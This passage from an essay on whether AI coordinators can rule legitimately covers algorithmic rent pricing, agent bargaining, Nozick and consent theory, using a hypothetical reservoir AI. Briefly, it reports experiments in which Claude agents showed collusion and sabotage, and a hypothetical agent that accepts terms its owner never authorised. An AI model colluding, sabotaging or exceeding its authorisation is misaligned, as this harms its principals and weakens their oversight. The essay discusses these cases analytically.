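If the landlords competed for only one month, each would gain by ignoring a recommendation to charge $1,200. Because they compete month after month, a landlord who expects his rival to follow the software may decide that undercutting isn't worth a price war. He can be more confident that his rival will follow it if the software accepts its own recommendations automatically. Rents could therefore stay high even though every landlord is free to reject the recommendations.

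That freedom doesn't help the tenants, who never used the software. Under premise 3, the landlords choose the rents themselves, but the tenants pay those rents.

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the agreement included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. Its terms concern how the software works:

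- When it recommends a rent, the software may generally use only the property owner's own private data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be able to reject or override any recommendation, and each must set its own conditions for automatic acceptance.
- Any limits on how far rents can rise or fall must be symmetrical.
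- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

The settlement needed a court's approval, and in May 2026 the government was still defending it against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in those lawsuits (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

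The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not establish whether they broke the law. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, although the renters' settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents. RealPage faced this litigation and the restrictions on its software even though landlords could reject its recommendations.

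The restrictions on data point to a difficulty for AI mediators that find deals by combining both sides' secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice objected to a similar practice because it held that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' private data. In an ordinary negotiation, the mediator combines secrets from opposing sides, and both have to accept the deal. Competing landlords, however, are on the same side, with their tenants on the other. An AI mediator would have to recognise this difference, and its users may not tell it that their agreement will harm an outsider.

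### Work through platforms

EU lawmakers have since regulated companies that organise work through software with the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831), adopted in 2024. It requires member states to presume that someone is a platform's employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them. The platform can challenge this presumption but must prove its case. The European Commission had proposed a list of signs of control, including limits on pay. The final directive relies instead on national law and practice, taking into account the Court of Justice's rulings.

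The directive also regulates the software, and many of these rules cover self-employed people too. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor and make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive doesn't cover services that mainly let people share or exploit assets, such as letting out a home. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring these rules into national law, so it is too early to know how courts will apply most of them.

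### Applying the tests to a coordinator

The legal cases suggest some questions to ask about any coordinator whose operator says that it only connects people. For the reservoir AI, the answers depend on how the councils use it:

- **Who sets the price?** The AI doesn't sell water, but its timetable and drought plan determine what each district gives up. If it draws the timetable by lot, it has little influence over that cost. If it chooses the baseline for measuring savings, it has a lot.
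- **Who can exclude?** When the AI only published forecasts and timetables, it couldn't keep anyone from pumping. Once the districts have bought pumps that respond only to its signals, it can.
- **Who can refuse a recommendation without loss?** A resident of the Californian village who declined an introduction lost only that introduction. The northern council can refuse the night turn, but it will then get only a trickle of water.

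The Airbnb ruling also raises the question of whether people have other channels. This affects all the answers, because a coordinator does much less harm by excluding someone who can get the same thing elsewhere.

A coordinator could pass every one of these tests and have considerable influence. The facilitators that moved donations away from Global Fund for Women set no prices, excluded nobody and only made suggestions, which people could refuse without penalty. The tests also cover only a coordinator's users. If the AI helped the three councils agree to take more water from the river that feeds the reservoir, each council might be free to refuse, but the villages downstream would get less water because of an agreement they hadn't been asked to join.

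## Many competing agents instead of one coordinator

Much of the reservoir AI's power comes from being the only coordinator that the three councils share. Someone who wants to keep the argument from the three premises could therefore give up the shared coordinator. Suppose every household, farm and company chose its own delegate agent from any provider, and these agents made millions of small deals with one another. No single system would set the agenda or decide who gets the night turn. Every outcome would come from bargains that either side could have refused, so it would be hard to say who was ruling.

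Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, describes such a world in detail. He builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase.

### Coase's argument

When one person's activity harms another, governments usually respond with a tax or a rule. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, the two people could settle the matter themselves.

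Suppose a factory gains 100 from a process that pollutes the air, and its neighbour loses 60. If the law allows the pollution, the neighbour would pay at most 60 to stop it and the factory would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the pollution continues. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory can buy her consent for anything between 60 and 100. At a price of 80, the results are:

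| Who starts with the right | Payment | Factory ends with | Neighbour ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | None | 100 | −60 |
| Neighbour | 80 to the neighbour | 20 | 20 |

In both cases, the factory pollutes and the total is 40. If the neighbour's loss were 130, the factory would stop polluting under either law, because clean air would be worth more to her than pollution is to the factory. So the law affects who pays, but not whether the factory pollutes once the two have bargained.

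In practice, bargaining is expensive. The deal in the second row creates a gain of 40. If finding each other, hiring lawyers and checking compliance would cost the two sides 50, they won't make the deal, and the factory will stay shut even though it is worth more than the harm it does.

### Krier's proposal

Krier thinks AI agents could nearly eliminate these costs. A negotiation that takes $10,000 in legal fees today might cost only pennies in computing. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent instantly works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or reroute the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to clear the road for her.

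People could pool their agents in voluntary bargaining clubs, and providers would compete to offer the most loyal agent. On questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents could cast equal votes on their owners' behalf, since Krier doesn't want everything to go to the highest bidder.

Krier also keeps the state, which would define property rights, run the courts that enforce the agents' contracts, and ban acts such as releasing a pathogen, which no payment could make acceptable. He therefore claims that agents can take over much of what governments now decide from above, but not that they can replace all authority.

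### Who sets the starting rights?

In Coase's example, the starting right is worth 80 to whichever side gets it. Krier accepts this and calls the allocation of these rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

Starting rights can also change what happens, because people can't offer money they don't have. Suppose the neighbour is the parent of the child with asthma, and wouldn't accept the pollution for less than 150, but has only 40 to spend. If she starts with the right to clean air, the factory won't pay enough to buy it, and the air stays clean. If the factory starts with the right to pollute, she can offer only 40, which is too little to stop it, and her child breathes the smoke. Krier acknowledges this problem too. He adds that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and that it is unclear whether their agents should correct for this.

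He proposes starting from the rights that centuries of court decisions have settled, and leaving changes to democratic politics. This is sensible for noise and smoke, but courts haven't settled many of the rights that matter most to agents, such as whether an agent may use its owner's account on a shopping site that objects. *Delegation Rights* (2026) compares a rule that lets the platform block the agent with one that protects the user's right to send it. The agent's abilities are the same under both rules, but the rule changes what the platform and the user each get if they fail to agree.

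Suppose the agent could save its owner 100. If the site can block it, the owner gets nothing without a deal, and an even split gives each side 50. If the owner has a right to use the agent and could save 70 without the site's cooperation, the two sides bargain over only the remaining 30. Splitting that evenly leaves the owner with 85 and the site with 15. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) report in *The Coasean Singularity?* that platforms are already using lawsuits and terms of service to keep outside agents away. They expect that settling the matter will take more litigation and regulation.

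### Who writes the rules of bargaining?

Agents can't bargain unless they share some way of making offers, proving whom they represent and paying. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming their price for accepting a factory's emissions. Somebody would have to check that each agent represented a different resident. Shahidi and colleagues discuss possible checks, including iris scans, and whoever ran such a system would decide who counted. Somebody would also have to decide which coalitions were legal, since landlords' agents could form one just as quickly.

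Easier negotiation also creates a need for new rules. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions harder or more expensive again, for example by charging for each post on a social network, though someone would have to set that charge.

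*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes a market in which authors' agents license their work to AI developers. The agents would find each other through standard protocols and negotiate within preset terms. Creative work would be private by default, and software would control access to it. This market would also involve pre-emptive governance, because a developer who thinks the law lets him use a work without a licence still couldn't access it.

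Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could manage without money, one of the oldest shared rules. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. Barter is difficult here because an apple grower who wants a chicken may find that the poultry farmer wants a toothbrush, not apples. The number of possible trading pairs also grows quickly, from 66 with 12 agents to 4,950 with 100.

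In Imas and Krishnan's experiments, bartering worked in very small groups of agents, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner improved the results only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The agents never began to use the IOUs as money, although they called this a good idea in their conversations. When they could post bids and offers on an exchange with money, every agent reached its goal.

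The exchange did far better than the planner, which supports Krier's preference for prices over planning. But the researchers, not the agents, created the exchange. The test was small and simple, and newer models might invent money for themselves. However, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Its experiments on groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

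Agents also need someone to enforce their deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may never build the lasting reputation that makes a promise credible. Krier would rely on automatic escrow and, if that failed, on the courts.

### Holdouts and the option fee

If a project needs everyone's consent, anyone can hold out for a huge payment. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept from a developer, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase their own payment.

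That isn't true of everyone if the club needs unanimous consent. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer would pay up to 240 in total. The lowest price that all three will accept is 60 each, or 180 in total. If the third owner claims that her minimum is 80, the total rises to 240, the developer still agrees, and she gets an extra 20. She may lose the sale if she misjudges how much the developer will pay, but she has a reason to try. The club could remove that reason by adopting majority rule, so that any two owners could bind the third. But the price could then fall to 20, and she would have to accept 20 for something worth 60 to her, which is hard to describe as a voluntary bargain.

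Faster agents wouldn't solve this, because people could still hide what they want. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem arises even between one buyer and one seller. If neither knows how much the other values the item, and a trade may or may not be worthwhile, then without an outside subsidy no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

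Krier suggests two further safeguards. The first is an "option fee", which requires people who keep naming very high prices to pay a percentage of those prices at regular intervals. At 1% a year, an owner who claimed she wouldn't accept less than 10 million would pay 100,000 a year. Most people who were bluffing would soon lower their price. But people who were telling the truth would pay the fee too. A widow who really wouldn't accept less than 2 million for the loss of her view would pay 20,000 a year to keep it, while a neighbour who would accept 500,000 would pay 5,000.

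If all the owners agreed to the fee before any developer appeared, it would be a term of a contract, like the deposits that the councils agreed to in the drought. But an owner who expected to hold out wouldn't agree to a fee for doing so. For the fee to apply to her, it would have to be compulsory, and somebody would have to set the rate and decide how to spend the money. It would then be a tax, and Krier himself calls it "a Harberger-style tax", after the economist Arnold Harberger.

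The second safeguard requires any group that blocks a project to compensate the people who lose by its decision, such as those who would have rented the new flats. The owners started with a right to refuse, but now they have to pay to do so, like Coase's neighbour when the law allows the factory to pollute. There may be good reasons for this change, since high rents harm people who have no say in the street's affairs. But somebody has to impose it on owners who prefer the old rule.

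### Deals that need many parties

Agents are less useful when a deal requires many parties. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) asks whether giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer could prevent excessive automation. It concludes that this wouldn't work, because the harm it studies passes from each firm to others through the market for their products. The firms would have to bargain with one another, and they couldn't sustain an agreement that included them all. Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

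The drought example shows one reason. A district that saves water gives up 2 units and provides 1 unit to every district, including itself. With three districts, if one refuses to join a water-saving deal, the other two each get back only the 2 units they gave up. They lose nothing by cancelling the deal, so they can credibly threaten to cancel it unless the third joins. With ten districts, each gains a net 8 units if all save. If one stays out, it gains 9 and the others still gain 7 each. The others would rather continue without it than cancel, so it can ignore their threats, and every district would like to be the one that stays out.

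A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign would solve this, provided that if one refused, the other nine couldn't make a new contract among themselves. AI agents might be better than people at binding themselves in this way. But something, usually a court, would have to stop their owners from changing the agents' instructions.

### Unequal money and unequal agents

Bids reflect what people can afford, so Krier suggests several ways to protect the poor. Governments or charities could give everyone an allowance of computing power to spend as they like, or a basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. He also expects agents to become so cheap that their quality won't depend much on wealth, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

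The trading experiments suggest that this comparison is too optimistic. In Project Deal, where some people unknowingly had a weaker agent, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model that way. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

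The gap could widen if agents negotiate constantly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares the likely result to high-frequency trading in shares and calls it high-frequency negotiation. A small advantage in each deal would add up over thousands of them. To keep the gap from widening, a public programme would have to give people agents roughly as good as the ones they bargain against, which would cost much more than giving everyone a basic agent.

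Krier also relies on competition to eliminate bad agents, which he expects users to identify quickly and abandon. In Project Deal, users rated their deals as almost equally fair whether they had the stronger model (4.05) or the weaker one (4.06), on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one. Customers who can't tell that their agent is worse have no reason to switch. Independent testers could publish comparisons, as they do for cars, but a score for haggling wouldn't show how well an agent understood a particular owner. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents agreed with their owners about which of two books was preferable 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

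### Why AI may favour the centre

Krier's case against planners comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather everything people know about their own circumstances. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case by turning local knowledge into data that a central office can collect and use.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. It asks whether the headquarters or the managers should own the cafés, given that people work harder when they keep more of what their effort produces. Let g be the factor by which coordination between the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let a be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without the headquarters. If one leaves out the terms that are the same either way,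 a manager's incentive is proportional to g/6 when the headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + a/2 when the managers do. The headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore better whenever:

g/6 > 1/6 + a/2, or g > 1 + 3a

For example, if a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, central ownership would be better whenever coordination raised the value of her effort by more than 60%.

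This assumes that the headquarters can use a café without the manager's knowledge of local tastes. If only the manager can have that knowledge, the headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, and local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. The headquarters also has to process all the information. With 11 similar cafés and *a* equal to one half, *g* would have to be above 8.8 if the headquarters could keep track of only two cafés, but only above 1.6 if it could keep track of all 11.

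Retailers have moved in this direction before. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that such trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those involving rare cases or split-second reactions, and laws may keep others local.

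The model is about firms, and no headquarters can buy the households in Krier's market. But his proposal also depends on making local knowledge readable by machines, the change that weakens Hayek's argument. Each agent learns how much its owner values, for example, a quiet Sunday, and turns that into a price. A company that could read all these preferences might arrange everyone's affairs better than the agents could by bargaining, and people might accept its offer. Krier hopes that cryptography will let agents use their owners' preferences without revealing them, which would keep that knowledge local. Whether bargaining remains decentralised may depend less on the number of agents than on who can read what they know.

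### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick described another way in which competition could lead to a single power. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined people who have rights but no government to protect them. At first they band together to defend one another, and later they pay private agencies to do it. Eventually the clients of two agencies get into a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick considered three possibilities:

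- The agencies fight and one of them usually wins, so the loser's clients switch to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own base, so people join the one that is strongest where they live.
- The agencies are evenly matched, and they agree to obey a common court because constant fighting is expensive.

In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes, though nobody planned it. Protection is unusual because its value depends on how strong an agency is compared with its rivals. Unlike a slightly worse loaf of bread, which is still worth eating, an agency that usually loses to its rivals is of little use to its clients.

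Nozick then argued that the dominant agency could stop outsiders from using unreliable methods to enforce their rights against its clients, as long as it compensated the outsiders, for instance by protecting them too. It would then be a minimal state that had arisen without violating anyone's rights. He meant this as a reply to anarchists who think no state could be legitimate. But even on his account, a company that had grown only by serving willing customers needed a justification for imposing its procedures on everyone else.

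### Would competing coordinators go the same way?

Skill at bargaining is also partly relative, as the price of the bicycle shows, so people will want an agent at least as good as everyone else's. But someone who loses a negotiation only gets a worse price and is still protected by the courts, so she has less reason to switch agents than a client whose agency keeps losing fights. Two people who are bargaining can also both hire the best agent, whereas two opposing agencies can't both win a fight.

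If everyone did hire the same agent, its provider would work for both sides. In Coase's example, agents from a single provider would bargain for both the factory and its neighbour, and could settle on any price from 60 to 100. A tendency to favour whoever made the first offer could shift as much as 40 from one side to the other. Across millions of deals, that provider would have the same kind of discretion as a single coordinator, even though every user had their own agent.

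Krier thinks this is unlikely because people can change agents easily, and because network effects are much weaker for agents than for social media. Shahidi and colleagues are less certain. A user's own agent can carry her preferences from one site to another, but an agent that a platform lends her, which they call a "bowling-shoe" agent, may steer her towards the platform's own offers and make it harder for her to leave. Training the large models behind agents also has high fixed costs. If providers need their own models to succeed, the market for agents may become as concentrated as the market for models.

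Nozick's third possibility, a common court, seems the most likely for agents. Several providers could survive, but they would need a common protocol and a quick way to settle disputes between their agents, since ordinary courts are too slow for deals that take a fraction of a second. Developers have already begun to create shared standards for communication between agents. An arbitrator that all the providers accepted would have power over every user, and a user who disliked its rulings couldn't escape them by switching providers.

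### What competition changes at the reservoir

Competing agents could take an important decision away from the reservoir AI. Suppose each council has its own agent, and pumping at night costs the northern district 5, the southern district 3 and the third district 6. If the current timetable gives the night turn to the north, its agent can pay the south 4 to take it. If the timetable gives the night turn to the south, the south keeps it, because no other district will take it for less than 5. Either way, the south pumps at night, and no coordinator chose this. This is an advantage over an AI that picks a timetable by its own criteria, because no single system has as much discretion, and one agent's mistake may harm only its owner.

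But the south ends up 1 ahead if the north starts with the night turn, and 3 behind if the south starts with it. Somebody has to set the original timetable, decide whether councils may sell their turns, and make the north pay what it promised. Better bargaining can't remove the need for these decisions, because the councils have to know what they own before they can trade it.

They could also bargain over the rules, but only under earlier rules about who takes part and what happens if they disagree. A further problem, which Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that the state enforcing those rules can't credibly promise not to abuse its power later, since nobody above it can enforce the promise. Krier proposes public records of what agents agree and automated audits of officials. These would make abuses easier to detect, but someone would still have to act on them.

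Economists who study these markets also expect someone to design them. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), call the outcome "a design choice". Tomašev and colleagues warn that without deliberate design, a vast agent economy will emerge that is closely tied to the human one. A failure among agents could then spread to the human economy, much as automated trading is thought to have caused the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices. Keeping the two economies partly separate would require collective action, because no company can do it alone.

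An agent can negotiate the night turn for one council without having a right to rule. But whoever sets the starting timetable and enforces the payments needs that right, even under premise 1, because both are binding directives.

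## What consent to a coordinator would require

People often acquire rights over others by asking for their consent and getting it. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, and the reservoir AI may keep a district's deposit because all three councils accepted that rule. Premise 3 requires only that people could have declined, even if nobody asked whether they agreed. Going along with a proposal could take the place of a right to rule only if it amounted to consent.

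### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A homeowner who consents to a builder knocking down her wall gives up her right to stop him. She has to consent intentionally and voluntarily, and she can't consent to him knocking down her neighbour's wall.

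People can give express consent, with words or a sign such as a raised hand, or tacit consent, by staying silent in a setting where everyone knows what silence means. In Simmons's example, a chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members now have to come on Tuesday, just as if they had all said yes.

Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), also by Simmons, separates what fully rational people would accept, what real people would have accepted if someone had pressed them, and what they would have accepted if they had been able to answer. Only the last can justify something the way actual consent does, for example when doctors treat an unconscious patient. Appeals to the other two are arguments that an arrangement is good.

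AI makes hypothetical consent more tempting, because a model can predict people's answers. The Habermas Machine already predicts how participants will rank its drafts. If the reservoir AI could predict correctly 95 times in 100 whether a council would accept a timetable, it might stop asking. But a council that is able to answer hasn't consented just because the AI can predict its answer. If a pipe bursts at three in the morning and nobody answers the phone, the AI can reasonably close a valve based on what the council would have said.

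### When silence counts

Simmons's conditions for tacit consent come down to four:

1. People know that the situation calls for their consent and that silence will count as giving it.
2. They know how to object and how long they have.
3. Objecting is reasonably easy.
4. Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences.

The chairman would break the third condition if members could object only by turning a back handspring, and the fourth if he had objectors imprisoned. He wouldn't break either just because members were nervous about speaking to him.

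Suppose the reservoir AI sends out next year's timetable and says it will take effect in four weeks unless a council objects. Whether this meets the first condition depends on who gets the message. If it goes to the engineers, who receive timetables all the time, the councillors may never learn that anyone wanted their consent. The second condition is easy to meet, provided the AI can't close the discussion early. The third is harder. If the objection form had boxes only for water pressure and cost, the northern council would have no simple way to object that the timetable is unfair.

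Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the date. During the four weeks, an objection only means that the AI has to draft another timetable. The north's silence in the third week may be consent, but its pumping at night a year later isn't, because it has no tolerable alternative once the other two councils have adopted the timetable. Premise 3 doesn't distinguish between the silence and the pumping.

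Clicking "I agree" under a website's terms of use is closer to express consent. The user knows that the button means yes, and she can refuse by closing the page, although she can't object to a single clause. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the service. She loses almost nothing by refusing the terms of a puzzle game, but she may lose a lot if she refuses those of a coordinator that all her neighbours use.

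The main problem with a user's consent is that she seldom knows what she is agreeing to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that ignorance of crucial facts can keep consent from binding, unless the ignorance is negligent. The philosopher T. R. Edward has challenged Simmons's demand for awareness with the example of a board member who stops listening. It may be fair to hold an inattentive board member to a one-sentence announcement, but it is less fair to hold a user to forty pages of terms, especially if every other service she uses has just as many.

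Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, find that American law has come to rely more on consent even as doubts have grown about whether people can really give it. Oman (2017), in *Reconsidering Contractual Consent*, thinks courts may enforce standard terms anyway, because meaningful consent isn't necessary to justify enforcing a contract. He may be right about courts, but his argument does not support premise 3, which relies on the user's choice itself to justify the outcome.

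Counting silence as agreement helps whoever needs the agreement. D'Angelo's *Deemed Consent in Condominiums* explains that some New York apartment buildings treat owners who don't vote as having voted yes, because boards often need large majorities and many owners ignore the ballot. Suppose a change needs the votes of 67 of 100 owners, and 45 vote for it, 10 vote against and 45 do nothing. The change fails under the ordinary rule but passes by 90 to 10 if silence counts as a yes.

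Some philosophers would accept looser conditions than Simmons's. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. This would suit the reservoir fairly well, because a council could still escape a timetable by showing that the notice never reached it. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. A coordinator that had run for ten years without complaints might then count as having consent. But David Hume described a usurper whose subjects hated him throughout his ten or twelve years in power, yet never even murmured because his troops kept such good order.

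### The sleeping passenger

John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to leave. Staying on board doesn't show that the man consents to the captain's rule.

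A child who grows up in the northern district once every pump there depends on the AI's signals is in much the same position as the passenger. Someone who moves to the valley knowing how the AI runs the water is closer to a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws, which Hume considered the truest tacit consent of this kind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply to Hume is that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible. They buy health insurance because they fear illness, and soldiers promise to lay down their arms if the enemy will spare them. Hardly anyone thinks these commitments are void, so the fact that Hume's passenger would drown if he left the ship doesn't show that he couldn't bind himself to the captain.

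That seems right, but the insurance customer signed a policy and the soldier gave his word, while the passenger hasn't yet committed to anything. He only stayed where he was, as he would have whether he respected the captain or loathed him, so his staying doesn't show whether he consents. If the captain wanted his consent, he could ask for it, but he would have to let the passenger refuse without throwing him overboard. A coordinator that people can't easily leave should likewise ask for an express answer and let them refuse part of its proposal. The northern council, for example, should be able to reject the deposit scheme and keep its pumping turns.

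Even express consent may not be enough. Exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage can both make consent involuntary, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the earlier example of two rival coordinators, every user would have reason to accept a fee of 6.9, because anyone who left alone would lose 7. The operator would be charging people for a danger that it controls, unlike an insurer, which doesn't make its customers ill.

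The soldiers complicate this answer, because the enemy who accepts their surrender is also the one threatening them. Perhaps the soldiers' promise binds them because armies would otherwise stop taking prisoners, and more people would die. Releasing users from a fee of 6.9 would do no comparable harm.

### Who may ask for objections?

The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer changed Simmons's boardroom example so that a window washer swings in from outside and proposes the Tuesday meeting. The board says nothing. Nobody would conclude that the members now have to attend, because a window washer has no standing to treat their silence as consent. Brilmayer was criticising the idea that states get their authority from tacit consent. If a state needs authority before it can treat silence as consent, its authority can't come from that silence.

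The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a proposer doesn't always need prior authority. If nobody has authority in a group yet, anyone may stand up, suggest how to organise it and ask for objections. If the three councils had no joint body, the first company to offer them a coordinator could be in this position. If the councils already had a water committee, the company would be more like the window washer.

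Anyone may make a proposal that takes effect only if others accept it. Standing matters when a proposal takes effect unless somebody objects, because people who prefer the current arrangement then have to act to keep it. Premise 2 lists proposing among the things a coordinator may freely do, without distinguishing these two kinds of proposal. The councils could vote to let the AI adopt timetables unless one of them objects, but that vote wouldn't entitle it to raise the deposits or replace itself with a newer model by the same procedure.

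### Four things to agree to

A council might agree to the use of the AI, to its method, to a particular outcome, or to later changes in the model. Agreeing to one doesn't mean the council has agreed to the others.

Using the AI is the weakest sign of consent. A council that sends in its meter readings lets the AI read them, but it doesn't agree to accept whatever timetable follows. Simmons similarly argues that voting isn't a sign of consent to the political system in most states as they are now, because the average voter probably doesn't intend to consent to anything.

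People can accept outcomes in advance by agreeing to the method that produces them. If all three councils accept a fair lottery for the night turn, the loser has little to complain about. But the councils need to know what the method is. A promise to treat the districts fairly wouldn't be enough, since Du found that models differ in how they combine people's preferences when nobody specifies a rule.

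Approving every outcome separately protects a council that doesn't understand the method, but it is slow and would let the north back out after losing the lottery. The councils could rely on an agreed method for ordinary timetables and vote on each drought plan, since drought plans would rarely be needed and could cause them large losses.

Changes to the model are easy to overlook because the timetable may look the same afterwards. *Unilateral Bylaw Amendments* (Choi, 2018) describes a similar problem in American company law. Changing a company's charter requires shareholders' approval, which can be slow and uncertain, but directors can amend its bylaws at a board meeting. Directors have used this shortcut against activist shareholders and lawsuits. An AI operator that can install a new model overnight has the same advantage over the councils.

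The councils wouldn't want to vote on every bug fix, so they could require the operator to run the new model on their last 100 timetabling decisions. If it made the same choices, the operator could install it without a vote. If it moved the night turn in 12 of the 100 cases, the councils would in effect have a new method and should vote on it. This check is incomplete, because two models that make the same choices in past cases may make different ones in a drought worse than any on record.

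### Agreeing on other people's behalf

A person who uses a delegate agent may have agreed only to let it make agreements for her, and how much that covers depends on what she authorised. Suppose the northern council tells its agent to bargain over pumping turns, and the agent gets a better turn by accepting a clause that doubles the deposits. The council authorised the bargaining, but it would be surprised to learn it had also given the coordinating AI more power over its money.

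The agent's provider has interests too. DeMott (2015) points out that an agent's duties to the person it represents don't necessarily govern their whole relationship, since the agent may also have contractual rights. For example, a provider might reserve the right to change the model or take a commission. If the coordinator's operator also supplied the agent, one company would both write the terms and accept them on the customer's behalf.

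People seem to want to make the final decision themselves when the stakes are high. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which summarizes answers from more than a thousand people, reports that about eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask permission in high-stakes matters, even if this makes them slower. In *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, Timour Kosters argues for civic agents with clear human confirmation and easy appeals. He warns that without such limits, groups might automate participation until "everyone feels represented and nobody feels responsible".

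But if an agent asked for confirmation 500 times a week, its owner would soon click yes without looking, which would recreate the problem of unread terms. It would do better to handle small, reversible deals alone and ask about the ones that last for years, cost a lot or give somebody new powers. The northern council's agent should have asked about the deposits.

Majorities also agree on behalf of other people. Consent theorists such as Locke held that nobody can come under a government without personally consenting, but also that a majority may choose the government. Simmons thinks the most generous way to reconcile these claims is that everyone first agrees to form a political community, and that this agreement binds them to accept the majority's choice. For the reservoir, all three councils would first have to accept majority rule. If two of them announced it and then gave the north the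 night turn, the north would not have consented to the rule or the result.

The councils are themselves deciding for their residents. Hume made a similar complaint about the English Revolution of 1688, when a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million. If each council has 15 members and decides by majority, 24 councillors could commit the whole valley to the AI with every council in favour. An election may give them the right to do so, but that right comes from democratic procedures, not from each resident's consent to the AI.

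Outsiders, such as the villages downstream, haven't agreed at any stage. On Simmons's definition, consent gives away a right that belongs to the person consenting. Just as the homeowner can't offer up her neighbour's wall, the councils can't give away the villages' water, so even a unanimous agreement among them can't justify taking more of the river.

Not everyone who loses by an agreement needs a veto over it. If the districts save so much water that a pump manufacturer sells fewer pumps, the manufacturer loses money, but it never had a right to those sales. But if the villages have a right to the river's usual flow, the councils would have to buy their consent or find a public body with the authority to decide between them.

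### When refusal may not deserve a veto

Suppose an epidemic reaches the valley and the AI has to assign patients to hospital beds in all three districts. The northern council refuses to share its beds because it is still angry about the night turn. If the AI needs every council's consent, patients in the south will die while the north has empty beds.

Functionalists hold that some ends are morally urgent enough to justify authority without consent, if the authority is necessary to achieve them. The ends they propose include rescuing people from violent disorder and securing minimally just terms of cooperation. Hume similarly thought people ought to obey government "because society could not otherwise subsist", and that adding a promise to obey gained nothing. On this view, the north's grudge shouldn't outweigh the patients' lives.

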